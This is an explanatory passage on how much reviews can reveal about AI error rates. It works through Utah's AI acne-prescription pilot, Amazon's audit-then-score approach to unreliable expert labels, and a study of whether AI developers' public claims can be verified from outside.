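In medicine, the cases a person checks can depend on a schedule. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterward until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm from a missed error.

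If all 500 reviews find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 0.6%, by the rule of three. The table shows the probability of finding no errors at different true error rates, assuming the physician catches every error and the cases are independent.

| True error rate | Chance that the first 100 reviews are clean | Chance that all 500 reviews are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.8% | almost zero |
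| 1% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 95% |

Five hundred clean reviews would practically rule out an error rate of 1%, but not one of 0.1%. At 0.1%, a service with 100,000 patients would give about 100 of them a wrong prescription. The physician stops approving prescriptions in advance after only 100 patients, when a clean record can't rule out error rates much below 3%. After that, a patient may start the wrong treatment before anyone reviews the decision.

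The physician may also miss errors. A review that covers only what the patient told the AI won't reveal an allergy the patient forgot to mention. A physician who catches half of all errors and finds none in 500 reviews could conclude only that the error rate is below 1.2%.

The weekly sample is needed because later patients may differ from the first 500, or the company may update the AI, and the early results would then be a poor guide to current performance. Suppose the physician checks 20 random cases a week. If the error rate jumped to 5%, the physician would have a 64% chance of seeing an error within one week and 87% within two. If it rose only to 1%, the first error would take, on average, more than five weeks to appear. The sample therefore protects patients better against a sudden failure than against a slight decline.

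### When specialists check research reports

The calculations for Utah mostly treat the physician's judgment as ground truth. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* tested how reliable expert judgments of this kind are. Amazon researchers asked specialists with PhD-level training to verify claims from AI research reports in their own fields, which included public health and environmental engineering. The researchers secretly included claims whose answers they already knew. Working alone, the specialists got only 60.8% of these right.

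Checking a single sentence in such a report takes long reading and sustained attention, because the sentence may combine evidence from several papers. The researchers don't think the specialists lacked knowledge.

A judge can learn very little from checks this unreliable. In the earlier report of 40 claims, passing five perfectly reliable checks raised the judge's confidence from 50% to 57%. If each check is right 60.8% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, passing all five raises it only to 52%. Even a completely true report would pass all five only 8% of the time.

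The researchers then changed what they asked the specialists to do, using a method they call audit-then-score:

1. An AI fact-checker compares its verdicts with the existing expert labels.
2. Where it disagrees, it has to submit evidence and explain why the label is wrong.
3. An auditor, who can be a human expert, compares this case with the reasons for the original label.
4. If the AI has made the stronger case, the researchers correct the label before they score the AI.

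Over four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 90.9%. Comparing two written cases seems to be much easier than starting from scratch, but the specialists also had more time and help in the later rounds, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from their new role. At 90.9% accuracy, five passed checks would raise the judge's confidence in the 40-claim report to 56%, almost as much as perfect checks would. However, a report whose claims were all true would still fail at least one of the five checks 38% of the time.

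In this method, the auditor checks the claims where the AI disagrees with the original label. Suppose the labels are right 60.8% of the time and the AI 83.4%, the accuracy that Amazon reports for its fact-checker on the finished test set. If their errors are independent and every claim is either true or false, they will disagree on about 43 claims in 100. The label will be wrong in about 33 of those, so most of the auditor's checks will find a wrong label. But the AI and the label will both be wrong on about 6 or 7 other claims, which nobody will check because the two agree. There will be more of these shared errors if the AI and the experts have the same misconceptions. Checking a few random claims where the AI and the label agree would give some idea of how many shared errors there are.

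### Claims that nobody outside can check

A check is possible only if the judge has the necessary information. In *From Claim to Check*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Chaudhury examined 61 claims that 12 AI developers made in 16 public documents about the performance, safety and reliability of their models. Chaudhury used six criteria to decide whether an outsider could verify each claim from what the developer had released with it.

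Of the 61 claims, about 13 (21%) were directly verifiable. Most of the others couldn't be verified because the wording was ambiguous, the developer hadn't fully described the test, or outsiders couldn't get what they needed to repeat it. If a judge drew five of the claims at random, on average about one would be checkable, and there is a 29% chance that none would be.

Chaudhury tested whether people could check the claims, not whether the claims were true. A developer might have good unpublished evidence for the other 48. The study is also small, and Chaudhury calls it a proof of concept, so the 21% may not hold for developers' claims in general.

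A judge who skips uncheckable claims and draws others instead will learn only about the checkable ones. These may well be more accurate than the rest, because developers probably find it easiest to be precise where their evidence is strongest. It would be safer to count an uncheckable claim as a failed check until the developer supplies the missing details. Chaudhury proposes a disclosure standard aimed at the same gaps, which would let outsiders spend their time checking claims instead of working out what they mean.
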